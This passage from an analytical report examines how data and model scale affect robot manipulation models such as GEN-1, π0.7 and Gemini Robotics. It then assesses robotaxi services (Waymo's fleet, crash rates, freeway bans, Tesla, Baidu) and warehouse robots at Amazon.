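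Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, tested four tasks in cluttered scenes, such as fetching a named drink from a shelf, using 6,400 demonstrations in all. Performance improved with more kinds of object but levelled off towards an upper limit, and their best strategy for collecting demonstrations reached about 85 per cent success. They recorded each task in only four places, which may partly explain the limit. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, also found power laws in imitation learning, but the constants depended heavily on the task and the model's design. An exponent measured on one robot is therefore a poor guide to the exponent for another.

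Lin and colleagues judged their models by trials on robots because the error on recorded movements, an open-loop measure, was often a poor guide to real performance. Companies with much larger data sets have nevertheless based their scaling laws mainly on that error.

### The GEN models

Generalist AI, a robotics company, has published results for three models, which it trained on its own data and tested itself. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes training on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. Baidu's small speech models similarly ran out of capacity in 2017, at a few million parameters.

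The company then gave its models further training on particular jobs and found that their error followed

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants that it fitted for each job. The company used the formula to predict performance with a billion sequences. Like OpenAI's formulas of 2020, it leaves out the irreducible loss, which can't be zero here because people do the same job slightly differently each time.

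Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and these are better evidence. With only 5.6 hours of data on the tasks being tested, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99 per cent, required both the full pretraining and over 550 hours of task data.

GEN-1, which followed in April 2026, needed about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist AI pretrained it, like GEN-0, only on recordings from devices that people wore while working, and had by then collected half a million hours of these recordings. The company compared GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version without pretraining.

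| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The value of pretraining is very clear here, but comparing GEN-0 with GEN-1 doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the company also changed its training methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and improved the software that runs the model. The company also chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99 per cent on every task attempted.

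The company also filmed long runs without human help. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99 per cent success rate would have about one chance in 70 million of doing that, so GEN-1 must be far more reliable than that on this task. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but this is much weaker evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds 97 per cent of the time would do the same in about 7 per cent of attempts, and a company can make several attempts and show the best.

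Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports how well a robot performed tasks after a single demonstration, with no change to the model's parameters. GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory for what its cameras and other sensors record, and the company placed one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds in this memory. On ten tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average. After ten training steps (ten small adjustments of the parameters) on five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83 per cent of the time.

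Some of the robot's behaviour went beyond the demonstrations. After training to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana in the same way. When it had a dustpan, it used the pan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company found no similar use of a dustpan in its data.

These tasks are short and simple, and a robot that fails 17 per cent of the time is not ready for work. But the amount of data needed to start on a new task has fallen from hours to minutes or seconds in less than a year. The most serious obstacle to a general-purpose robot is that developers have to record every job in advance, and they won't have to if this trend continues.

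### The data gap

To illustrate the shortage of robot data, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading 12 trillion words at 240 words a minute would take 50 billion minutes, or about 95,000 years without a break. By comparison, Generalist AI's half a million hours of data come to 57 years.

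Goldberg doubts that simulation, video or remote control will close this gap soon. He recommends using conventional engineering, with explicit models of geometry and physics, to build robots that do limited jobs reliably enough to sell. These robots would collect data while they work, as Waymo's cars do. Goldberg co-founded a company that follows this plan with parcel-sorting robots.

Generalist AI takes the opposite view, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". In late 2025 it was collecting 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years to collect, so the claim depends on faster collection. The company's dataset almost doubled in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1, and about 11 more doublings would bring it to 100,000 years. That would take between four and five years at the same pace, or 11 years at one doubling a year. At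 an assumed $10 an hour, the wages would come to about $9 billion. That sum is large but no longer absurd for this industry, since xAI paid not much less for Colossus.

The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of handling objects, but nobody knows how to weight the two. A robot model doesn't have to learn what a cup is from movement data if a vision-language model already supplies that knowledge. On the other hand, the results of Lin and colleagues suggest that many hours of data from the same few warehouses are much less useful than the same number of hours spread over many homes, a difference that a count of hours leaves out.

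### Broader training and larger models

*π0.7* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence tried to get more from each kind of data by training a model on a mix of them: recordings from many different robots, human video, and attempts by earlier models, including clumsy ones. Mixing these naively gave poor results. The company therefore labelled each recording with details such as its speed and quality, so that the model could learn from a slow, poor attempt without imitating it when asked for a fast, good one. The model has 4 billion parameters for language and vision and 860 million for movement, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

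The company looked for tasks that the model had not learned directly. The robot was told to put a sweet potato into an air fryer and completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company searched its data and found only two of its own recordings that involved an air fryer, plus some from a public data set.

In another test, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though all its folding data came from a smaller robot. It succeeded as often as expert operators who averaged 375 hours of practice at remote control but were also using those arms for this job for the first time.

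The model can thus combine skills in new ways, but customers still adapt it one task at a time. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other firms in October, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One firm needed four days of this cycle to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of a part. Some early users, a few of them already doing commercial work, also had trouble with their network connections, because the models run on distant computers.

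In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind model that controls humanoid robots from the feet to the fingertips and lets several robots work together. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that dexterity still lagged behind. In November, the company followed with *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which it says improves dexterity, reliability and safety.

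All these robot models are small compared with language models. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, for example, uses a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues tested whether a much larger one would help. They kept the design of the action head, the demonstrations and the amount of training the same, and varied only the vision-language model, using six that ranged from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. With ten demonstrations per task, the largest reached 87.8 per cent success on one set of simulated tasks. This was slightly better than NVIDIA's 2-billion-parameter model, which reached 85.6 per cent with 50 demonstrations per task.

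Larger models did not always score higher, however. On a test that changes the objects or surroundings after training, the largest model scored 45.1 per cent and none of the others more than 31.3. One model with 32 billion parameters scored 22.8 per cent, while a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29.3. In simulated kitchens, with 100 training demonstrations per task, all the models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters scored between 43 and 46 per cent, and the largest model scored 54.9. The largest model comes from another developer and has a different design, so better pretraining may explain its higher scores as well as size does.

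Running such a model on a robot was practical. It uses only part of its network for each token and does not write out any reasoning, which kept the time to produce each sequence of movements to 216 milliseconds, compared with 115 for the 2-billion-parameter model. It needed four data-centre chips instead of one.

### The price of precision

A robot that works in one factory doesn't have to cope with new kitchens, but it may have to fit parts together with very little room for error. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how much data this takes. In a simulator, they trained a robot arm to push a square peg into a square hole, varied the gap between peg and hole from 10 millimetres down to 4, and found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate follows

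log N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations and P is the size of the gap. The constant c is the limit of the system, the gap at which no amount of data would be enough, and m and n set how fast the cost rises. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. The published constants are consistent with one another if the logarithm is to base 2, and they then give these numbers:

| Gap | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
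|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

The largest figures are long extrapolations from training sets of a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, and each combination of gap and training set had only one training run. Even so, greater precision requires a much larger increase in data when the robot must also be reliable. Tightening the gap from 10 to 4 millimetres takes 17 times as much data if the robot is allowed to fail half the time, but about 12,000 times as much if it is allowed to fail one time in ten. Many assembly jobs need much tighter fits than 4 millimetres.

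Learning robots might still be able to do precise work, because c depends on the equipment. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered it. A better pretrained model might also help. In Yu and colleagues' test with a real robot, the 552-billion model plugged in a charger in nine of ten trials and the 2-billion model in four, with most of the gain in lining up and inserting the plug. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. According to the law, though, recording more demonstrations would not be enough by itself to make systems like the one Xu and colleagues tested highly precise.

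### Touch and built-in structure

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and publishes dated predictions about robots, argued in 2025 that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from video. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips can take several times as long to light a match, even though they can see it. In Brooks's view, deep learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures in forms that preserve what people hear and see. Nobody has done the same for touch. If he is right, more video won't help, because video doesn't contain the information that guides the fingers.

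Developers can reply that their robots already do some of this work, such as packing phones and plugging in a charger. Both tasks involve contact, and a camera can pick up some of its effects, such as a cloth stretching or a plug tilting. These results refute the claim that useful handling requires a sense of touch like a human's, but they don't demonstrate the kind of skill Brooks has in mind. For example, Generalist AI's scaling curve for a job that includes buttoning clothes measures the error in predicted movements, not how many buttons the robot fastened.

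*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* supports Brooks on the value of feeling contact and challenges the idea that robots need large data sets to make use of it. Li and Brock (2026) taught a robot seven tasks, including opening locks with keys, working a coffee machine and assembling furniture parts. After one demonstration of each task and a few corrections, the robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

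Their method relies on the way objects restrict movement. A drawer can only slide, and it stops when fully open, so a robot that pulls gently and feels the resistance doesn't need to know the drawer's exact position or length. The software describes every task as a series of movements of four types: sliding along a line, turning, moving across a surface, and moving freely. After the demonstration, the robot repeats the movement with small pushes to find out which type applies at each stage. When it fails, a person guides its arm back, and the software adds that correction to the series. On a new lock or drawer, the robot follows the same series and gets the distances and angles from what it feels.

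The force sensor sits in the robot's wrist and measures only the overall push and twist, so even very coarse touch sensing can replace a great deal of data. But the method is less general. The four types suit doors, drawers and parts that slot together, because people design such things to move in simple ways. A shirt or a bag of salad has no comparable structure, and for such objects there is no obvious alternative to models trained on large data sets. Developers may well combine the two approaches, since nothing prevents them from adding force sensors to a robot that runs a large model and recording the measurements.

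### Success over many steps

Errors compound over a long job, as in the earlier example of a ten-step answer. If one failure ruins a 20-step job, a robot that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time will finish the job about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20).

| Success at each step | Success at a 20-step job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

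GEN-1's 99 per cent success rate is for whole short tasks, such as folding one box. Clearing a kitchen after dinner involves dozens of tasks of that length, with objects the robot has never seen, in a room nobody has set up for it.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the robot can't recover. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, its success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and it completes the whole job 98 per cent of the time. That has the same effect as cutting errors tenfold, so GEN-1's ability to put down a badly held washer and grasp it again is more important than it looks. Recovery works only for mistakes that the robot can undo, such as dropping a sock, and not for those it can't, such as breaking a glass.

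If a robot cannot recover from a failed step, raising its success rate on the whole job from 82 to 99 per cent requires cutting the failure rate at each step by a factor of 20. In Lin and colleagues' mouse task, the shortfall fell as the training data became more varied, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. If failures fell in the same way, a developer would need recordings from about 400 times as many places.

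## Robotaxis in public service

Driverless taxis are the most advanced of the applications people expect from scaling in cars and robots. Customers pay for the rides, and California requires operators to report their rides, miles and collisions. These records measure deployment directly but are less useful for identifying its causes, because a taxi service depends on sensors, maps, remote staff, permits and money as well as on its model.

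### The size of Waymo's service

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. It has opened in most of its other cities since the start of 2025. Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports figures that Bloomberg gathered for September 2026.

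| Region | Cars | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | dozens each | 50 to 60 or slightly more each |

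That makes at least 3,800 cars, more than half of them in California. The service areas total about 1,600 square miles, under 2 per cent of US urban land. Companies open service in new cities in stages. In Dallas, Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list in February 2026, carried nearly 150,000 of them, and opened the service to everyone in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

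Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). By February 2026 it had given 20 million rides, 15 million of them in 2025 (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). If it has given 400,000 to 500,000 a week since then, the total would now be around 40 million. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is almost certainly too high, because it assumes 1.4 million a month in the Bay Area alone, and Waymo reported fewer than that for all of California in an average month last summer.

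Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total at over 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That figure is plausible, since Waymo added 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September.

### Rides, empty miles and remote help in California

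Waymo's quarterly reports to the California Public Utilities Commission are the most detailed public record of any robotaxi service. Hubbard (2026) analysed the reports for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The second-quarter totals for rides and miles below, and the collision rate, are calculated from the percentage changes he gives.

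| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average trip with a passenger | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Remote assistance per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions of any severity | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | about 10 | 6.0 |

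September was the busiest month so far, with 1,528,823 rides, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier but only 8 per cent more than the previous peak in April. Growth in California has therefore slowed a good deal, even though Waymo kept adding cars.

Most of the extra driving was without passengers. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, with a passenger on board for 4.25 of them. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that the partial return of freeway service may have left cars badly distributed. The filings don't show which explanation is right. Waymo earns nothing on the empty miles but still pays for electricity, wear and remote staff.

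Waymo's remote assistants helped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or once every 206 miles and about four times per 100 rides. That is 73 cases an hour across the state, which six people could handle on average if each case took five minutes. Waymo needs more staff than that for busy periods and other duties. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. At that ratio, remote help costs far less than a driver in each car.

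Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's service is highly automated but not autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes. Under SAE International's definitions it still counts as Level 4, since the remote staff give advice and the car does the driving. Waymo says an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Even so, Reimer is right that the current service would not run without the people behind the scenes.

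### Two freeway pauses in one year

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars in Phoenix and the Bay Area repeatedly drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that more than a dozen incidents led to the recall, which consisted of a software update.

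Freeway rides returned gradually from the end of July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

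Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides everywhere, though it continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Customers could previously take freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The California ban does not affect city streets and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

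Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and the cars hit nothing. But the mistake had come back after a recall meant to remove it, which suggests that the update handled the closures Waymo had already seen better than closures in general. Unlike one driver's inattention, a flaw in shared software can also make every car in a fleet misread the same closure, as three did on the same day.

Waymo appears to have lost customers because of the first pause. Rides in California fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, then jumped in September. Some of the dip may have been seasonal. Trips also grew longer before freeway access had fully returned, so freeway access can't explain all of the changes.

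### Revenue and losses

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division that also includes several unrelated businesses. The division's revenue, which comes mainly from robotaxi rides and internet services, was $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, 8 per cent more than a year earlier. Its operating loss rose from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion over the same period.

At an assumed fare of $20, half a million rides a week would bring in about $130 million a quarter, roughly a third of the division's revenue. If Waymo also caused half of the division's loss, it lost about $160 per ride. Most of that would be spending on engineers, new cars and cities that have not opened yet, and these costs shrink per ride as the service grows. The long-run economics depend on whether fares in an established city like Phoenix cover the cost of its own cars, depots and staff, which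 Alphabet has not disclosed.

Investors are willing to wait for a return on robotaxis. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, at a valuation of $126 billion, and took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October. The size of these sums shows how far robotaxis are from paying for their own expansion. A company without such backing might have had to stop, however good its driving model was.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

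The largest comparison is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. The human rates come from police reports and traffic counts for passenger cars on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo weights these rates toward the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly within a city. Both the Waymo and human rates include all crashes, regardless of fault.

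| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections than expected from human drivers (15 rather than 404), but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes (88 rather than 169). Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and they include cases where another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind, which Waymo's software can do little to prevent.

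Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. Its most debatable choices have little effect on the result. For example, Waymo assumes that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, human drivers would have about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

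Another doubt is that injuries may have fallen partly because many of the cars are empty and have no one inside to hurt. In California, almost half the miles are now driven without a rider. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply, because empty seats don't explain the drop in airbag crashes.

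The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo compares its cars with the average of all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones and those in old cars. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because there are no data on how many miles they drive. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars only with drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers.

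*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, is the best independent study. Researchers checked each federal report from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and cases in which no real crash had happened, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each remaining crash. Of the 736 public-road crashes, 22 per cent met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, according to TechSpot, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

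For injury crashes alone, the IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the IIHS is an outside group that used different years and a different method, so their agreement is the strongest reason to believe it. Police-reportable crashes were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and they were 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The gap arises partly because the two figures count different kinds of crash, and probably partly because Waymo gives extra weight to busy districts.

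*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. It covers every company that files federal reports, and the mix of crash types is consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections and crashes with no other vehicle fell the most. The mix doesn't show how often a company's cars crash, though. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so the evidence that robotaxis are safer than human drivers applies only to Waymo.

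Waymo's record is also limited to the conditions in which its cars have driven. Its comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles, and none of the cities included gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Reimer objects that Waymo keeps changing its software, so a total built up over years may not describe the present version. Waymo pools all versions because smaller samples would be less conclusive. The objection is mild for now because most of the miles are recent, but a bad update could do harm for some time before it showed in the average.

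Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a count that ignores fault has to include the death. By the RAND calculation described earlier, a fleet with one death needs to drive about 435 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

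The rate of serious injuries is the best available substitute for the rate of deaths, because many of the same things cause both. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo built both the simulation and the software, so this is weaker evidence than the record on the road.

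### Tesla's service

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat to supervise. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By November the company was also serving Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Most of the cars are Model Ys, but customers in Austin and Dallas may get a Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

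Tesla also runs a service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but there a driver supervises at the wheel. Kothari attributes this to California's rules, though the same rules allow Waymo to carry passengers there without a driver. California requires companies to obtain permits for driverless taxis, whereas Texas and Florida put fewer obstacles in the way.

Tesla's robotaxi service is small. Tesla announced on 3 September 2026 that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Waymo drives that far in California in about three days. Lambert noted in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) that Tesla had only 34 cars in October for an enlarged area in Houston. The size of Tesla's service area is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is to get a ride.

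One million miles is also too few to judge safety. Average human drivers would have about four police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a couple more or fewer could easily be due to chance. The much longer record of Tesla's customers doesn't show how safely the cars drive unsupervised, because those customers are supposed to watch the road and step in before a crash.

### Baidu, Pony.ai, WeRide and Zoox

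The robotaxi service closest in size to Waymo is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and a peak of over 250,000 a week that October. Waymo's average for 2025 was similar, at about 290,000 rides a week.

Pony.ai, another Chinese company, had 961 robotaxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen in November 2025. It announced that its newest cars were covering their own running costs in Guangzhou, though the company as a whole was still making a loss. WeRide had about 750 robotaxis at around the same time and obtained a permit for fully driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi. These companies were all expanding quickly, so their fleets are probably much larger now.

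Amazon's subsidiary Zoox builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel and seats passengers face to face. Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and to some riders in San Francisco two months later. Rides were free at first because a company needs a federal exemption to charge for rides in a vehicle without manual controls. The IIHS study lists ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, but a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. Chinese operators publish even less data that outsiders could use to compare their vehicles with human drivers.

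### How much of this is due to scaling

Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020, before the recent large models existed, so a limited driverless service did not depend on them. Its expansion has since sped up. Waymo took 11 years to open its first city to the public and four more to reach its fourth, but it launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026. It credits part of its progress to its move to larger models, which it also uses to train smaller ones that can run in a car. Larger models would explain the faster expansion if they cope better with unfamiliar streets, but so would $16 billion, more experience and more permits. Waymo has published no comparison that separates these causes.

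Waymo has a much larger driverless service than Tesla, and had a lead of several years, even though Tesla has more driving data. By Tesla's own count, its owners had driven about 7 billion miles with its supervised driving software by the end of 2025, over 20 times the distance Waymo's cars have covered without a driver. Tesla can also collect video from far more places. The amount of driving data therefore does not seem to determine which company leads.

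One reason is that some miles are more useful than others, and Tesla can upload and use only a small part of its owners' driving. When an owner takes over from the software, nobody learns for certain whether the car would have crashed. These data are good for finding difficult situations but poor for measuring how often an unsupervised car would fail. Waymo has fewer miles but knows the outcome of each.

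Sensors are probably more important. Tesla relies on cameras, so its software has to infer distance from images. Waymo adds lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures speed and works in fog and heavy rain. If cameras and lidar each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and failed independently, together they would miss only one in a million. With the optimistic exponent of 0.5 used earlier, a developer would need a million times as much data to get the same thousandfold improvement. Real sensors don't fail independently, since a thick spray of mud can blind several at once, but even a much smaller gain would be hard to match with more data.

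Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras, and the software must then determine which to rely on. Such conflicts are a real engineering problem, but Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that developers can solve it.

Waymo also makes the driving task easier by operating only in areas it has mapped in detail. The maps show where the lanes and traffic lights should be, so the cars can devote their computing power to what has changed. Reliance on maps may explain the recurring trouble with closed ramps and work zones, where the road no longer matches the map. This explanation is unproven, because Waymo treats its map as one input among several and has not published a full account of why the cars entered these areas.

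Tesla argues that its late start will not matter because cameras are cheap, its factories already build cars in large numbers, and a system that doesn't need a detailed map of each city could spread almost as fast as a software update. The jump from 380,000 to a million miles in about six weeks is consistent with this argument, though it started from a very low base. The 34 cars in Houston are evidence against it. Tesla isn't short of vehicles, since it built about 4,500 a day in 2025, more than Waymo's whole known fleet. Something else must be limiting the service, most likely that the software is not yet reliable enough for Tesla to risk large numbers of unsupervised cars, which would mean it can't yet use its manufacturing advantage.

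Mapping does not seem to slow Waymo down much, since it can open three cities at once. Its costs are the more serious weakness. A rival with much cheaper cars could charge lower fares and serve suburbs where an expensive Waymo would sit idle too long. That would require camera-only driving to become about as safe as Waymo, which is the part of Tesla's case that depends on scaling.

Remote staff allow a company to start a robotaxi service long before its model can handle every situation. When the model is uncertain, the car can stop and request help, which takes a few minutes of a staff member's time. Waymo's cars need help about once every 200 miles but are in a crash with an injury only about once every 1.5 million miles. Remote staff can't help when the model is wrong but not uncertain, because the car doesn't request help. This may have happened with the cars that drove past the closure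 signs.

Where a company may use its driving technology also depends on its permits. In August 2026 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, and the number of census tracts in its filings rose from 1,796 to 6,298. Three months later, another state agency withdrew Waymo's permission to use freeways, which matter most for longer trips across an area of that size. Waymo could therefore sell only a more limited service on 12 November than on 10 November, although its driving model was much the same.

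## Robots at work

Robotaxis compete mainly with human drivers. In factories and warehouses, a robot that runs on a large model competes with human workers and also with older robots, which already do much of the work without such a model and are still by far the most common robots in service.

### Machines that follow a program

The International Federation of Robotics counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year. Most industrial robots are arms that weld, paint or move parts along a path an engineer has programmed. The arms don't need to recognise parts, because a conveyor or clamp presents each one in the same position. When the product changes, an engineer reprograms the arm.

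Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Amazon alone has more than a million robots, and most of them only move goods. One model, Hercules, can lift up to 567 kilograms. It slides under a set of shelves and carries them to a worker, who takes out the item, so the robot doesn't have to grip individual products.

Learned models can also help such machines. The Robot Report noted in 2025 that Amazon expected DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates its mobile robots, to improve their travel times by 10 per cent. Across a fleet of that size, this may be worth more to Amazon today than a much larger advance in handling objects.

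### Picking single items

Amazon has only a few thousand arms that grip products or parcels directly, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site. The three kinds it describes include Robin and Sparrow. Robin lifts parcels out of a pile, using a model trained on records of earlier attempts to predict which grip is most likely to hold. The model raised Robin's success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 per cent, cutting failures by about a fifth. Sparrow gathers leftover stock into fuller containers and uses broadly trained models so that engineers don't have to write rules for every product.

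Vulcan has the hardest job, picking items from crowded compartments at the top and bottom of the shelves, where people need a ladder or have to crouch. It pushes other items aside and limits its force to avoid damaging them. From January to March 2025 it attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, or 90.9 per cent. But its software passed about 19.4 per cent of requests to people because it could not plan a way to get the item out. If Vulcan attempted all the remaining requests, it completed about 73 per cent of the total.

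Each failure wastes the robot's time and adds to traffic on the warehouse floor, because the shelves then have to travel to a station with a person. Most of the shortfall came from planning, so better models could help a good deal, though some items may have been in positions that the gripper couldn't reach with any plan. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

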